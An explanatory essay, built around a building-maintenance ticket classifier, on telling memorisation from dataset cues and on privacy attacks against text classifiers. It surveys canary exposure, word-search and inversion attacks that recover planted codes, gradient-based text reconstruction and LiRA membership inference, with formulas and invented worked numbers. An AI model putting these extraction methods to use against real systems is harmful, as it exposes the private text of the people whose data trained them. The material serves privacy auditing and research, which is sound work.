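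Neither algorithm requires the remaining words to be adjacent, but the engineer's six words are a continuous phrase. A 60-word ticket has more than $10^{18}$ subsets of words but only 60 × 61 / 2 = 1,830 continuous phrases, so the engineer can test every phrase and be sure of finding the shortest one that keeps the label. One pass of backward selection needs the same number of predictions. The six words contain 21 continuous phrases, and if "lift stuck" is enough for "urgent", the label is no evidence that the Tuesday inspection matters.

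## When does a short phrase show memorisation rather than an ordinary cue?

The ticket classifier gives "lift stuck since the Tuesday inspection" a 97% probability of being urgent. Memorisation is only one of at least four possible explanations.

The phrase may contain a sound cue. A stuck lift really is urgent, and "stuck" would probably mean the same in another company's tickets.

A short phrase may contain an annotation artefact, a pattern that comes from the way people produced the data. The best-known cases are in SNLI, where crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that followed from it, one that might be true and one that contradicted it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that many workers used the same shortcuts. For contradictions they often wrote "nobody", "no" or "sleeping", since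 sleeping rules out almost any activity. For sentences that followed from the caption, they replaced "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example included the sentence "There are animals outdoors".

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It got 67% of the labels right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label, although the label is supposed to depend on the caption. Three stronger models that were also given the captions scored 92% to 93% on the pairs that the simple classifier had labelled correctly, and 69% to 73% on the others.

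Sound cues and artefacts are both dataset cues.

The classifier may also be overconfident on an input unlike its training data. One SNLI caption describes a man and a woman dancing in the street. Feng and colleagues reduced the sentence "Two man is dancing on the street" to "dancing", and their model still predicted "contradiction", with 71% confidence. Most people would say "dancing" fits the caption.

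Finally, the classifier may have memorised the tenant's three complaints. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results:

| Explanation | Matches in the training set | Retrained without the matches | Random phrases of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cue | Many, mostly with one label | Hardly changes | Rarely as confident |
| Annotation artefact | Many, mostly with one label | Hardly changes | Rarely as confident |
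| Overconfidence | Possibly none | Hardly changes | Often as confident |
| Memorisation | A few | Confidence falls | Rarely as confident |

### Searching the training set

The engineer can begin by searching the tickets for the phrase. An exact search finds it in all three complaints, but it would miss a copy with one word changed. Researchers use several measures to find near-verbatim matches:

- **N-gram overlap** is the share of the phrase's n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, that also occur in the other text.
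- **Longest common substring** is the longest unbroken run of words that the two texts share.
- **Edit distance** is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

The measures can disagree. The table compares the engineer's phrase, which has four three-word runs, with three invented variants:

| Variant | Three-word runs shared | Longest shared run | Edit distance in words |
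|---|---|---|---|
| lift stuck since the Thursday inspection | 2 of 4 | 4 words | 1 |
| lift still stuck since the Tuesday inspection | 3 of 4 | 5 words | 1 |
| since the Tuesday inspection the lift is stuck | 2 of 4 | 4 words | 6 |

The last variant has almost the same words in a different order, yet its edit distance is as large as that of six unrelated words, so an engineer who used edit distance alone would miss the similarity.

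The length of the match matters too. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of checks for test questions that have leaked into training data. GPT-4's developers looked for shared strings of 50 characters, and Llama 3's developers looked for shared runs of eight tokens. The lift phrase has only 39 characters, so it is too short to trigger the 50-character check by itself.

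Comparing characters is also safer than comparing tokens, because a tokeniser can split the same string in different ways. Prashanth and colleagues first used sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning, to find similar passages, and then kept those with a small edit distance in characters. Converting everything to lower case also helps, since a change of capitals can produce completely different tokens.

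### Counting how often the phrase goes with the label

Once the engineer has found the matches, the next step is to see whether they are numerous and consistent enough to make the phrase a dataset cue. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard statistic for this. Let $n$ be the number of times the phrase occurs, $p$ the share of those occurrences that carry the label, and $p_0$ the label's base rate, which is its share of the whole dataset. Then

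$$z = \frac{p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

The denominator is the amount by which the share would typically vary by chance if the phrase had nothing to do with the label. Half of the company's tickets are urgent, so $p_0 = 0.5$. The lift phrase occurs three times, always in an urgent ticket, which gives

$$z = \frac{1 - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/3}} = 1.73.$$

Now suppose the word "stuck" occurs in 300 tickets, 270 of which are urgent. Its share is lower, at 0.9, but its $z$ is 13.9.

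Anyone who tests thousands of words will find some with a high $z$ by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words from SNLI and set a threshold of about $z = 5$, which leaves at most a 1% chance of even one false positive. When the base rate is one half and every occurrence has the same label, $z = \sqrt{n}$, so a phrase would need at least 25 occurrences, all labelled urgent, to reach that threshold.

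Even 1.73 overstates the evidence. The formula relies on an approximation that holds only for large $n$, as Gardner and colleagues point out. It implies that chance would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time, but the exact figure is 12.5%, the probability that three coin flips all come up heads. The formula also treats the three tickets as independent, although they are copies of one complaint about one lift, so the staff in effect made a single decision and $n$ is closer to one.

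A low $z$ means only that the data give little reason to treat the phrase as a general rule. This is true of almost any rare phrase, including those that have no effect on the classifier, so a low $z$ does not show that the classifier memorised the phrase. The engineer also needs to count the shorter phrases and single words inside it. If "stuck" has a $z$ of 13.9, that word could easily account for the label, whatever the $z$ of the full phrase.

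Gururangan and colleagues instead used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which for a word and a label is the logarithm of $p/p_0$. PMI ignores $n$, so the lift phrase scores 0.69 and "stuck" only 0.59. They therefore added 100 to every count before calculating PMI, which changes the scores to about 0.01 and 0.39, a more sensible order.

Both measures describe the dataset and do not show whether the classifier uses the cue. To check that, Gardner and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on SNLI and then gave it single words. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest, among words that occurred at least 20 times. The label's probability averaged 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones. In a RoBERTa fine-tuned on a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference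 was only 2 points. Gardner and colleagues caution that a classifier may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

A ranking by $z$ can also miss a cue that a model uses. In the film reviews that Pezeshkpour and colleagues studied, BERT relied on ratings such as "8/10", yet Gardner and colleagues' test ranked some ratings among the top ten words but none among the top five.

### Telling a sound cue from an artefact

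Gardner and colleagues argue that in language understanding every simple correlation between a word and a label is spurious. On this view, even the correlation between "amazing" and positive reviews is an artefact, because negation or sarcasm can reverse the word's meaning. This is a reasonable standard for testing whether a machine understands language, but it is too strict for a company that wants to sort its tickets.

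Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that there are different kinds of correlation and that we cannot distinguish them by counting. Suppose 90% of restaurant reviews that mention pizza are positive, because these reviewers happen to like pizza, and 90% of reviews that contain "delicious" are positive too. If both words are equally common, they have the same $z$. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves the correct label unchanged, while replacing "delicious" with "greasy" reverses it.

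Counting can also miss a word that affects the label. If reviewers use "isn't" equally often in positive and negative reviews, its $z$ is zero, even though adding it to a sentence can reverse the label. Eisenstein concludes that identifying a harmful correlation requires knowledge of the task.

The engineer can test a word in a ticket by changing it and asking the staff whether they would change the ticket's label. They probably would if "stuck" became "serviced", but not if "Tuesday" became "Thursday". "Stuck" would then be a sound cue, while any effect of "Tuesday" on the classifier would have to come from an artefact or a memorised example.

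### Comparing with random phrases

To test for overconfidence, the engineer can take 1,000 random six-word phrases from tickets outside the training set and count how many the classifier labels "urgent" with at least 97% confidence. If the count is 400, the lift phrase is not special, but if it is only ten, general overconfidence is a less likely explanation.

Even ten in 1,000 may be too many to show memorisation if the engineer found the phrase by searching. A 60-word ticket contains 55 six-word phrases. If each has a 1% chance of reaching 97%, and the chances are roughly independent, about 42% of tickets will contain at least one such phrase. A fairer test is to run the same search on new tickets and compare the best phrase from each ticket. Feng and colleagues' comparison with random words does not help, because it measured people's preferences and not the model's confidence.

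Another approach is to check whether similar training examples support the answer. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, did this using Deep k-Nearest Neighbors. The method saves each layer's vectors for every training text. For a new text, it finds the 75 training texts with the most similar vectors at each layer. The conformity score is the share of these neighbours that the model assigns to the predicted label, and it measures how well the training data support the prediction. Classifying by these neighbours changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point on six tasks. The networks were older recurrent and convolutional models, so the results may differ for fine-tuned encoders.

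With 75 neighbours, a phrase with 97% confidence and low conformity could indicate either overconfidence or memorisation. Even if the three lift complaints are the phrase's closest neighbours, they make up only 4% of the total, and the other 72 may be evenly split between the labels. The engineer should therefore read the closest few tickets as well as calculate the score.

### Retraining without the matching tickets

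Only memorisation predicts a large change when the company removes the three complaints as a group and retrains.

Suppose the company trains 100 classifiers on all the tickets and 100 without the three complaints. On average, the first group gives the lift phrase a 0.97 probability of being urgent, and the second gives it 0.55. The complaints therefore add 0.42 to the probability and raise the odds of "urgent" from about 1.2:1 to about 32:1. Together with a $z$ of 1.73 and the fact that random phrases rarely score so high, this is good evidence of memorisation. As a control, the company should also retrain without three random urgent tickets and check that the phrase's probability stays near 0.97.

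The average probability is still above one half, so many of the retrained classifiers would probably still output "urgent", and an engineer who looked only at the label could miss the effect.

If the classifier had instead learned "stuck" from hundreds of other tickets, the phrase's score might fall only from 0.97 to 0.95, even though the training set contained three exact copies of the phrase.

A drop to 0.55 also does not show which words the classifier had memorised. The engineer can find out by testing parts of the phrase on the same two groups of classifiers. If the score for "lift stuck" falls sharply but the score for "since the Tuesday inspection" is near 0.5 in both groups, the classifier learned from the complaints that stuck lifts are urgent, which is useful. If the score for the Tuesday part also falls sharply, the classifier has memorised a detail unrelated to urgency.

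### Why a textual match is not proof

The clearest evidence that a match can be misleading comes from text generators. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. For each model, they collected the training sequences it could complete word for word, producing the next 25 tokens when given the first 25. The model with 1.6 billion parameters could complete about 150,000. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the sequences, although none appeared in full in their training data.

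Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the test with a model of 1.5 billion parameters from the OLMo 2 family. They retrained the model without 1,000 sequences that an earlier version could complete, and the retrained model completed 74.4% of them. Many of the sequences the earlier version could complete were software licences and other standard text. Such text exists in many slightly different versions, which probably helps to explain the high figure.

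Liu and colleagues searched the training data for texts close to a few of the surviving sequences and found near-duplicates in every case. They also tried a stricter deletion, removing any passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target sequence. The retrained model completed only about 1% of the target sequences, and a larger share of these were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

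Finding a model's output word for word in its training data does not show that the model needed that copy to produce the output. A match is even weaker evidence when the model is a classifier with only two labels.

A model may have memorised a text even if the training data contains no exact match for it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned several generators on up to 2,000 copies of a short text, such as part of a news article, with different tokens replaced at random in each copy. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, could complete a text word for word after training on copies in which about half of the tokens were random. A search of those copies for long exact matches would have found none.

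These results also affect the retraining test. If the company deletes the three complaints but leaves a fourth version that says "elevator" instead of "lift", the classifier's confidence on the phrase may stay near 0.97, and the phrase may seem to be an ordinary cue. Broader removal helps. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) studied text generators that had memorised 177 email addresses during rounds of further fine-tuning. When the researchers removed every text in the relevant round that matched the names in an address and repeated the training, the models no longer reproduced 167 of the addresses. But if the company removes every ticket that mentions a stuck lift, it also removes the evidence for a sound cue, and a drop in confidence no longer shows memorisation of one complaint. It should therefore remove only texts that look like versions of the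 same complaint.

### A gap in the research

No published study appears to have cut classifier inputs down to short phrases and then searched the training set for those phrases. Researchers have tested each step separately, but nobody seems to know what share of such phrases come from memorised examples rather than from ordinary cues or the classifier's overconfidence.

The closest work, *DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024), goes in the opposite direction, starting with phrases that are common in the training data and keeping those that often occur with one of the model's predictions. It inserts each phrase into neutral texts, for which the model's prediction is close to 50%, and keeps the phrase if the average probability of the associated label rises above 70%. In one set of film reviews, 350 common phrases led to 154 rules, including one that "because he's" makes a fine-tuned BERT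 predict a negative review. When Zhang, Setty and colleagues planted meaningless phrases in a large share of the training texts, nearly always with the same label, the method found them in three of four datasets.

The neutral-text test would also be useful for the lift phrase, because it gives the classifier some context around the six words. But DISCO would never select the phrase, because it requires a phrase to occur at least 20 times in the smallest case and 200 times in the largest, and the tenant sent the complaint three times.

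## Can training text be recovered from a classifier?

A tenant may wonder whether a customer who bought the classifier, but doesn't have the training tickets, could use it to recover the tenant's complaint about the lift. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of such attacks on image models, distinguishes them from membership inference, in which the attacker already has an example and tests whether the model was trained on it. Recovering an unknown text requires a search, and ten words from a vocabulary of 17,000 can form about $2 \times 10^{42}$ sequences. The attacker therefore needs something to narrow the search, which may be most of the text, a short list of candidate words, or a language model that writes plausible sentences. Each of these makes it harder to tell how much of the recovered text came from the classifier and how much the attacker guessed.

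### Canaries and exposure

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) dealt with this problem in text generators by planting texts that nobody could guess, which they call canaries. The tester chooses a fixed format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, fills in the digits at random and adds the sentence to the training data. After training, the tester compares the probability the model assigns to the planted sentence with the probabilities it assigns to the other sentences that could have been planted.

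Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of all possible fillings, here $10^9$ of them, and let the canary's rank be its place when they are sorted from most to least likely. Then

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 \text{rank}.$$

A canary in first place has the maximum exposure, about 30 in this format. If the model retained nothing about the canary, it is equally likely to land anywhere in the list, so its median exposure is 1. When a canary's exposure is $e$, a fraction $2^{-e}$ of the alternatives are at least as likely as the canary, so a tester can estimate exposure by scoring a random sample of them instead of all billion.

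Carlini and colleagues planted the number 281265017 in five megabytes of financial news and trained a small recurrent network on the text. The network ranked the planted number as the most likely candidate, and the runners-up mostly differed from it by a digit or two. Despite this high exposure, the network would not necessarily write the number unprompted. After "The random number is", it gave the highest probability to the digit 0, although the planted number starts with 2.

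The same measure works for a classifier if it uses the probability of the label instead of the probability of the text. Suppose the company plants a ticket that is labelled "urgent" and contains the door code 4827. After training, it measures the probability the classifier gives to "urgent" for the same ticket with each of the 10,000 possible codes. If the planted code ranks tenth, its exposure is 13.3 − 3.3 = 10. A code would rank tenth or higher by chance in about one in a thousand tests.

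A high exposure is harder to get from a classifier than from a generator, because a classifier is never trained to predict the code. It may get the label right from the words around the code, in which case all 10,000 codes give nearly the same probability. A classifier also doesn't generate codes, so the attacker has to supply every candidate and look for small differences in that probability.

### Searching for a missing word

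Elmahdy and colleagues tried to recover training text from a BERT classifier. They fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 Reddit posts to predict which of 100 subreddits (discussion forums) each post came from. Each canary was a sequence of ten words drawn at random from about 17,000, such as "expected Disney activated Fulton rebel scalp Stark fraud myths Palestine". They added 100 copies of one canary to the training set, all labelled with the rarest subreddit.

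The attacker in their experiment has the first nine words and the label $y$, and can query the model for label probabilities. The attack tries every word $v$ in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ as the tenth and prefers the one that makes the label most likely:

$$x_{10} = \underset{v \in \mathcal{V}}{\arg\max}\; P(y \mid x_1, \dots, x_9, v).$$

At first this revealed very little, because BERT already predicted the subreddit confidently after seven to nine words of the canary, and the last word made almost no difference.

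They therefore added supporting canaries. Each of the other 99 subreddits got one text with the same opening words and a different random ending. The opening alone no longer determined the label, so BERT had to rely on the ending to fit the training data. With these canaries and 100 guesses, the attack found the last word in 8 of 10 runs, or 9 of 10 when it slightly penalised words that were common in the training data. Guessing at random would succeed in 0.58% of runs. A word ranked in the top 100 of 17,000 candidates has an exposure of at least 7.4. The attack found the last two words in 2 or 3 of 10 runs, and never found the last three.

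Success also depended heavily on the number of copies. The table gives the share of ten runs in which the attack found the last word, with supporting canaries in all other subreddits:

| Copies of the canary | 50 guesses | 100 guesses | 200 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Random guessing | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

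When only one other subreddit had supporting canaries, the success rate with 100 copies fell to 0.4 or 0.5. When none did, it was 0.1, or one run in ten, however many guesses the attacker made. Random guessing would produce at least one success in ten runs about 11% of the time with 200 guesses and 3% of the time with 50, so the single success is probably real, but it is weak evidence.

Since the words were random, knowledge of English could not have helped, and nearly all of the success with supporting canaries must come from what BERT retained. However, the conditions favoured the attacker. The canary made up about 1% of the training set, the attacker had nine tenths of the canary, and 99 other texts had been written to make the last word matter. Suppose instead that an attacker had "lift stuck since the Tuesday" and wanted the sixth word. The classifier would have been trained on three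 copies of the complaint and on other urgent tickets containing "stuck", so almost any ending would give a probability close to 97%.

Something like supporting canaries can arise without anyone planting them. If a company's tenants report problems through a web form that adds "My door code is" and a number to each ticket, the company will have hundreds of tickets that differ mainly in the number, some labelled urgent and some routine. A classifier that fits all of these labels has to use the numbers.

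Elmahdy and colleagues also suggest using the attack for auditing. Someone who suspects a company of training on their posts could publish canaries and later check whether they can be recovered from the company's classifier. A Reddit user can choose a canary's label by choosing which subreddit to post it in.

### Putting the word-prediction head back

BERT is pretrained to fill in missing words, but a developer who turns it into a classifier replaces its word-prediction head with a classification head. In *Deconstructing Classifiers*, Elmahdy and Salem (2023) put the original head back onto the fine-tuned encoder. This requires the classifier's weights, whereas the earlier search needed only its label probabilities. Given a sentence with one word masked, the combined model ranks the whole vocabulary as possible replacements. The attacker then inserts the candidates one at a time and re-ranks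 them by the probability the classifier assigns to the known label.

The experiment used 14 sentences of five or six words, each planted 5, 25 or 100 times among 10,000 Yelp reviews labelled with one of five star ratings or 10,000 Reddit posts labelled with one of 100 subreddits. Some were ordinary English ("King James is the best"), some were nonsense ("Johnstone doctrines raiding dispatch internship"), and two contained a made-up social security number. The comparison was pretrained BERT, which had not been trained on the planted sentences, so its correct guesses could come only from general language patterns. It ranked "move" tenth as the last word of "Love makes the chest move" and "internship" 25,646th as the last word of the nonsense sentence above.

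Their results allow a rough separation of recall from guessing. The table gives the average place of the right word over the 14 sentences, where lower is better:

| Method | 5 copies | 25 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched BERT | 6,857 | 6,857 | 6,857 |
| Fine-tuned encoder with word head, Yelp | 7,360 | 7,795 | 7,411 |
| Fine-tuned encoder with word head, Reddit | 7,314 | 7,359 | 6,752 |
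| Label probability only, Yelp | 2,418 | 2,335 | 3,141 |
| Label probability only, Reddit | 3,619 | 1,230 | 887 |

On average, the reattached word head did no better than a BERT that had never been trained on the sentences, and its rankings hardly improved as the number of copies rose from 5 to 100. They should have improved if fine-tuning had stored the sentences in a form the head could use. Rankings by label probability did improve with more copies on Reddit, where the right ending of "My social security number is 1968" rose from 5,951st place to 308th and then 65th. On Yelp they did not improve on average, perhaps because Yelp's five labels give the attacker a much coarser signal than Reddit's 100.

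Elmahdy and Salem report that combining the two steps cuts the number of candidates by a factor of up to 50 and ranks the right word higher than label probability alone does. The ranking improvement may be overstated, because their figures look as if the candidate list ended exactly at the right word, and an attacker would not know where to end it. For ordinary sentences, the unmodified BERT was usually the better source of candidates, which means much of the gain came from predictable English.

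They used a more natural example to confirm the effect of supporting canaries. They planted five sentences, each with a different social security number. Recovery was much better when the sentences had different labels than when they shared one. Doubling the length of the sentences made little difference. Each test hid only one word, which they name as the main limitation.

### Working backwards from the label

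An attacker who has the model's weights can also use model inversion, which keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to minimise the loss for a chosen label. This avoids trying words one at a time, but it is awkward with text because an input halfway between two words is not a word.

Parikh, Dupuy and Gupta (2022), in *Canary Extraction in Natural Language Understanding Models*, found a way around this for the kind of model that voice assistants use. It was a recurrent network that gave each utterance an intent, such as playing music, and each word a tag that marked names, places and so on. For every unknown position $i$, the attack keeps a list of adjustable scores $z_i$, one per candidate word, and turns them into weights $a_i$ with a softmax:

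$$a_{i,v} = \frac{e^{z_{i,v}/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_{i,j}/T}}.$$

The network receives the weighted average of the candidates' word vectors at that position. Gradient descent changes the scores to lower the loss on the known intent and tags. The temperature $T$ falls during this process, which pushes each average towards the vector of a single word. When Parikh and colleagues adjusted the word vectors directly instead, the attack did about as well as guessing.

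Researchers planted canaries such as "my pin code is" followed by four random digits in a dataset of voice commands. The attacker knew the opening words, the intent, the tags and the number of missing words, and chose each missing word from ten digits or, in another format, twelve colours. With 1,000 copies of the canary in the dataset, the attack recovered the whole four-digit code in half of the ten trials, compared with a 1 in 10,000 chance by guessing. With one copy, it recovered 10% of the codes and 33% of the four-colour sequences. When the attacker already knew the area code, the attack also recovered the last seven digits of a ten-digit phone number from a single copy in 10% of trials, compared with a chance of about 1 in 10 million by guessing.

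These successes are recall, because random digits can't be guessed from general language, and they needed far fewer copies than the attack on BERT. The labels probably explain much of the difference. Each canary had its own intent, "PinIntent" for the codes, and a tag called "canary" for the secret words. The attack looked for the input that best fitted these labels, and the network had learned them only from the canary. The equivalent in the ticket classifier would be a third label that staff had used for a single complaint. Because "urgent" covers half the tickets, the input that best fits it would more likely be a mixture of typical urgent words.

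Other results are harder to explain. The attack worked less well with more than 1,000 copies, and it did not work best on the smallest dataset, which should be the easiest to memorise. Parikh and colleagues say they are unsure what makes the network vulnerable. The attack almost never recovered a complete canary when they stopped training once the loss on held-out data stopped falling.

Rebuilding a whole text without knowing any of its words is much more ambitious. In *Text Revealer*, Zhang, Hidano and Koushanfar (2022) attempted this on BERT classifiers of Yelp reviews and of short messages labelled with one of six emotions. They trained each classifier on a random 20% of its dataset, which they treated as private, and used the other 80% as public text. They collected common phrases from the public text and fine-tuned GPT-2, a text generator, on it. GPT-2 then wrote continuations of these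 phrases, while the attack kept adjusting GPT-2's internal state so that the classifier would give the text a chosen label with more confidence.

They measured success by the share of words in the private texts that the attack recovered, leaving out very common words such as "the". They compared it with GPT-2 writing on its own and with a simple inversion that adjusts word vectors without a generator:

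| Share of private words recovered (%) | Emotion messages | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without the classifier | 59.42 | 73.22 |
| Simple inversion without GPT-2 | 34.33 | 75.56 |
| Full attack | 67.76 | 84.29 |

GPT-2 alone scored 73% on Yelp without using the classifier, so that score reflects only its general knowledge of restaurant reviews. The simple inversion scored slightly higher, even though Zhang and colleagues describe its output as meaningless combinations of words. The measure therefore seems to reflect how much of the vocabulary appears anywhere in the output, and is a poor test of whether any review was reconstructed.

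The classifier added 8 to 11 percentage points, but some of that gain may not come from memorisation. Any competent classifier trained on other reviews would also steer GPT-2 towards words that suit a one-star or five-star rating. Running the attack on such a classifier would show how much of the gain came from the private texts.

The published examples are loose paraphrases. For the private message "i feel blessed amazed and yes very excited", the attack produced "i feel blessed and grateful for the amazing new life". Part of this resemblance comes from selection, because Zhang and colleagues paired each output with the private text that shared the longest sequence of words with it. Among thousands of short messages about feelings, one is likely to look similar.

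The same experiment shows that a classifier can memorise labels without its training text being recoverable. The Yelp classifier was right on 95% of its training reviews and 64% of reviews it had not been trained on. By Feldman's reasoning, that gap implies an average memorisation score of about 0.3, which is very high. Yet an attacker with all the weights and many similar reviews recovered only the gist of the training reviews.

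Zhou, Zhu and colleagues reach similar conclusions in their 2024 survey, *Model Inversion Attacks*. They class the attack by Parikh and colleagues as recovering only planted canaries, and the GPT-2 attack as recovering text representative of a label rather than exact inputs. Wen and colleagues note that some researchers make the same criticism of inversion on images, arguing that it yields only a typical member of each class.

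### Names in the inputs of a generative model

A classifier built from a generative language model may still be able to generate text. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied personal details that appear only in such a model's training inputs, not in the outputs it learns to produce. In one of their three tasks, they fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to sort about 30,000 synthetic financial documents into 52 types, which raised its accuracy from 12% to 87%.

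One study looked for leaks by giving a model the 50 tokens that come before a person's name in a training document and checking whether it continued with the right name. The model did so 3,601 times after fine-tuning, compared with 3,402 times before. The number of different names fell from 1,758 to 1,720. In a separate comparison, the extraction rate rose from 10.0% to 11.3%. A model could therefore produce most of the "extracted" names without fine-tuning. The documents reuse stock names such as "John Doe", and a model can probably also copy a name that appears earlier in the prompt.

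Other details changed more. Correct street addresses rose from 577 to 990 and email addresses from 2,176 to 2,695, while company names fell from 3,092 to 2,892. The rise in addresses is the best evidence in this experiment that training on labels alone can make a model more likely to reproduce its inputs. It is not conclusive, because fine-tuning also familiarises the model with the style of the documents, which could help it guess addresses it was never trained on.

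The two other tasks used German hospital records, and neither was simple classification. One was to extract tumour details from pathology reports, and the other was to write follow-up plans from discharge summaries. Given the 50 preceding tokens, the model produced no correct names from the pathology reports and one from the discharge summaries, both before and after fine-tuning. When the prompt for the discharge summaries also included the first letter of the name, fine-tuning raised the count from 25 to 91 in one run, but four runs with other random seeds gave 29 to 36. How often a name occurred in the records explained little of how often the model produced it.

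Szep and colleagues also tried more suggestive prompts, such as one that presents the request as a data recovery task. For the discharge summaries, they counted every name in the output that occurred anywhere in the records, even if it was in the wrong place. The fine-tuned model produced 46,186 such names, compared with 45,637 before fine-tuning. Without that baseline, an auditor could easily mistake common German names for leaked patient names.

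These prompts don't work on a classifier that returns only label probabilities. If the company built its ticket classifier from Llama but replaced the layer that predicts words with a two-label head, the customer would have to reattach the original layer, as Elmahdy and Salem did with BERT. If the company kept that layer and instructed the model to answer "urgent" or "routine", anyone who can type freely into the system could try the test directly.

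### Text recovered from shared gradients

Federated training creates a different leak. Several companies train one classifier without pooling their tickets, and each sends a central server only the gradients it calculates on its own tickets. Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026) explain in *FEDSPY-LLM* that these gradients are combinations of the vectors of the words in the input, so they narrow down which words were there. An attacker at the server can look for a text whose gradients match the ones received. Early attacks, from 2019, handled one text at a time, while recent ones handle batches of 128. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) recovered training sentences almost perfectly from models including BERT, on data including the film reviews of SST-2. The recovered text had over 99% overlap with the original in words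 and word pairs, even though the participants trained and shared only adapters, which are small modules added to the model. This leak does not depend on memorisation, because the gradients expose a ticket during training whether or not the finished classifier retains anything of it. A customer who receives only the finished classifier does not have access to those gradients.

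## Can an outsider tell whether a text was in the training set?

An outsider who cannot recover the tenant's complaint from the classifier may already have a copy of it. Suppose the tenant sent the same email to the lift contractor. The contractor can run the email through the classifier and judge from the label probabilities whether the company trained on it, a method called membership inference. If it did, the tenant must have complained to the company too. The tenant could use the same method to check whether the company trained on their messages.

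### From a loss threshold to reference models

The simplest attack relies on the fact that training lowers the loss on the training texts. The contractor takes the probability $p$ that the classifier gives to "urgent", calculates the loss $-\log p$, and concludes that the email was in the training set if the loss is below a chosen threshold.

Novak and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks on NLP Text Classifiers*, fine-tuned DistilBERT for three epochs on 80% of the SST-2 training texts, then tested whether an attack could tell those texts from SST-2's separate validation set. The attack reached an AUC of 0.580 on DistilBERT and 0.562 on a much simpler classifier based on word counts. AUC is the probability that an attack gives a random training text a higher score than a random new text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

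Even these modest figures may be too high. DistilBERT's average loss was 0.05 on the texts it was trained on, 0.23 on the 20% of the training set held out from training, and 0.45 on the validation set. The last two groups were both new to the classifier, yet its loss was almost twice as high on the validation set. The validation texts must be harder for some reason besides being new, and the attack benefits from that.

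A loss threshold also does not account for how hard each text is. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) points out that attacks of this kind cannot reliably tell an easy text outside the training set from a hard one in it. Any competent classifier gives a very low loss to a ticket reporting smoke in the stairwell, whether or not it was trained on that ticket.

LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack that Dentan and colleagues used, corrects for difficulty with reference models. The attacker trains many classifiers on similar data, some with the email and some without it, and records the probability $p$ that each gives to the email's label. As Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) explain in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, the attacker converts each probability to $\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which makes the values roughly follow a normal distribution.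 The attacker then fits one normal curve to the models trained with the email and another to those trained without it, and compares how well each curve accounts for the value $\phi_{\text{obs}}$ from the company's classifier:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}.$$

If the two curves are accurate, no other test based on the same value finds more training texts at the same false alarm rate.

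The table applies both attacks to two tickets. The numbers are invented, and every curve has a standard deviation of 2. The numbers for the lift complaint fit the earlier example, in which 92 of 100 classifiers trained with its three copies labelled it "urgent", compared with 41 of 100 trained without them.

| | Lift complaint | Smoke in the stairwell |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "urgent" from the company's classifier | 97% | 99.9% |
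| Loss | 0.030 | 0.001 |
| Average $\phi$ of models trained with the ticket | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| Average $\phi$ of models trained without it | −0.46 | 6.8 |
| Likelihood ratio | 6.5 | 1.0 |

An outsider using a loss threshold would pick the smoke ticket as the more likely training text. The likelihood ratio shows that the classifier's answer on that ticket doesn't indicate whether the company trained on it, while its answer on the complaint is 6.5 times more likely if the company trained on the complaint than if it didn't.

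Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 reference models for each of their tests. The contractor would also need a few thousand tickets similar to the company's, which may be harder to get than the computing power. A version that needs less computing power uses only models trained without the email, so the attacker can reuse them for every candidate text, but it was much weaker in their tests.

### Why the false-positive rate matters

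Most of the texts that an outsider might test were never in the training set, so an attack that is right slightly more often than chance produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the contractor tests 10,000 emails, of which the company trained on 100:

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training emails flagged (true-positive rate) | 60% | 5% |
| Share of other emails flagged (false-positive rate) | 40% | 0.01% |
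| Training emails flagged | 60 | 5 |
| Other emails flagged | 3,960 | 1 |
| Share of flagged emails that were in the training set | 1.5% | 83% |

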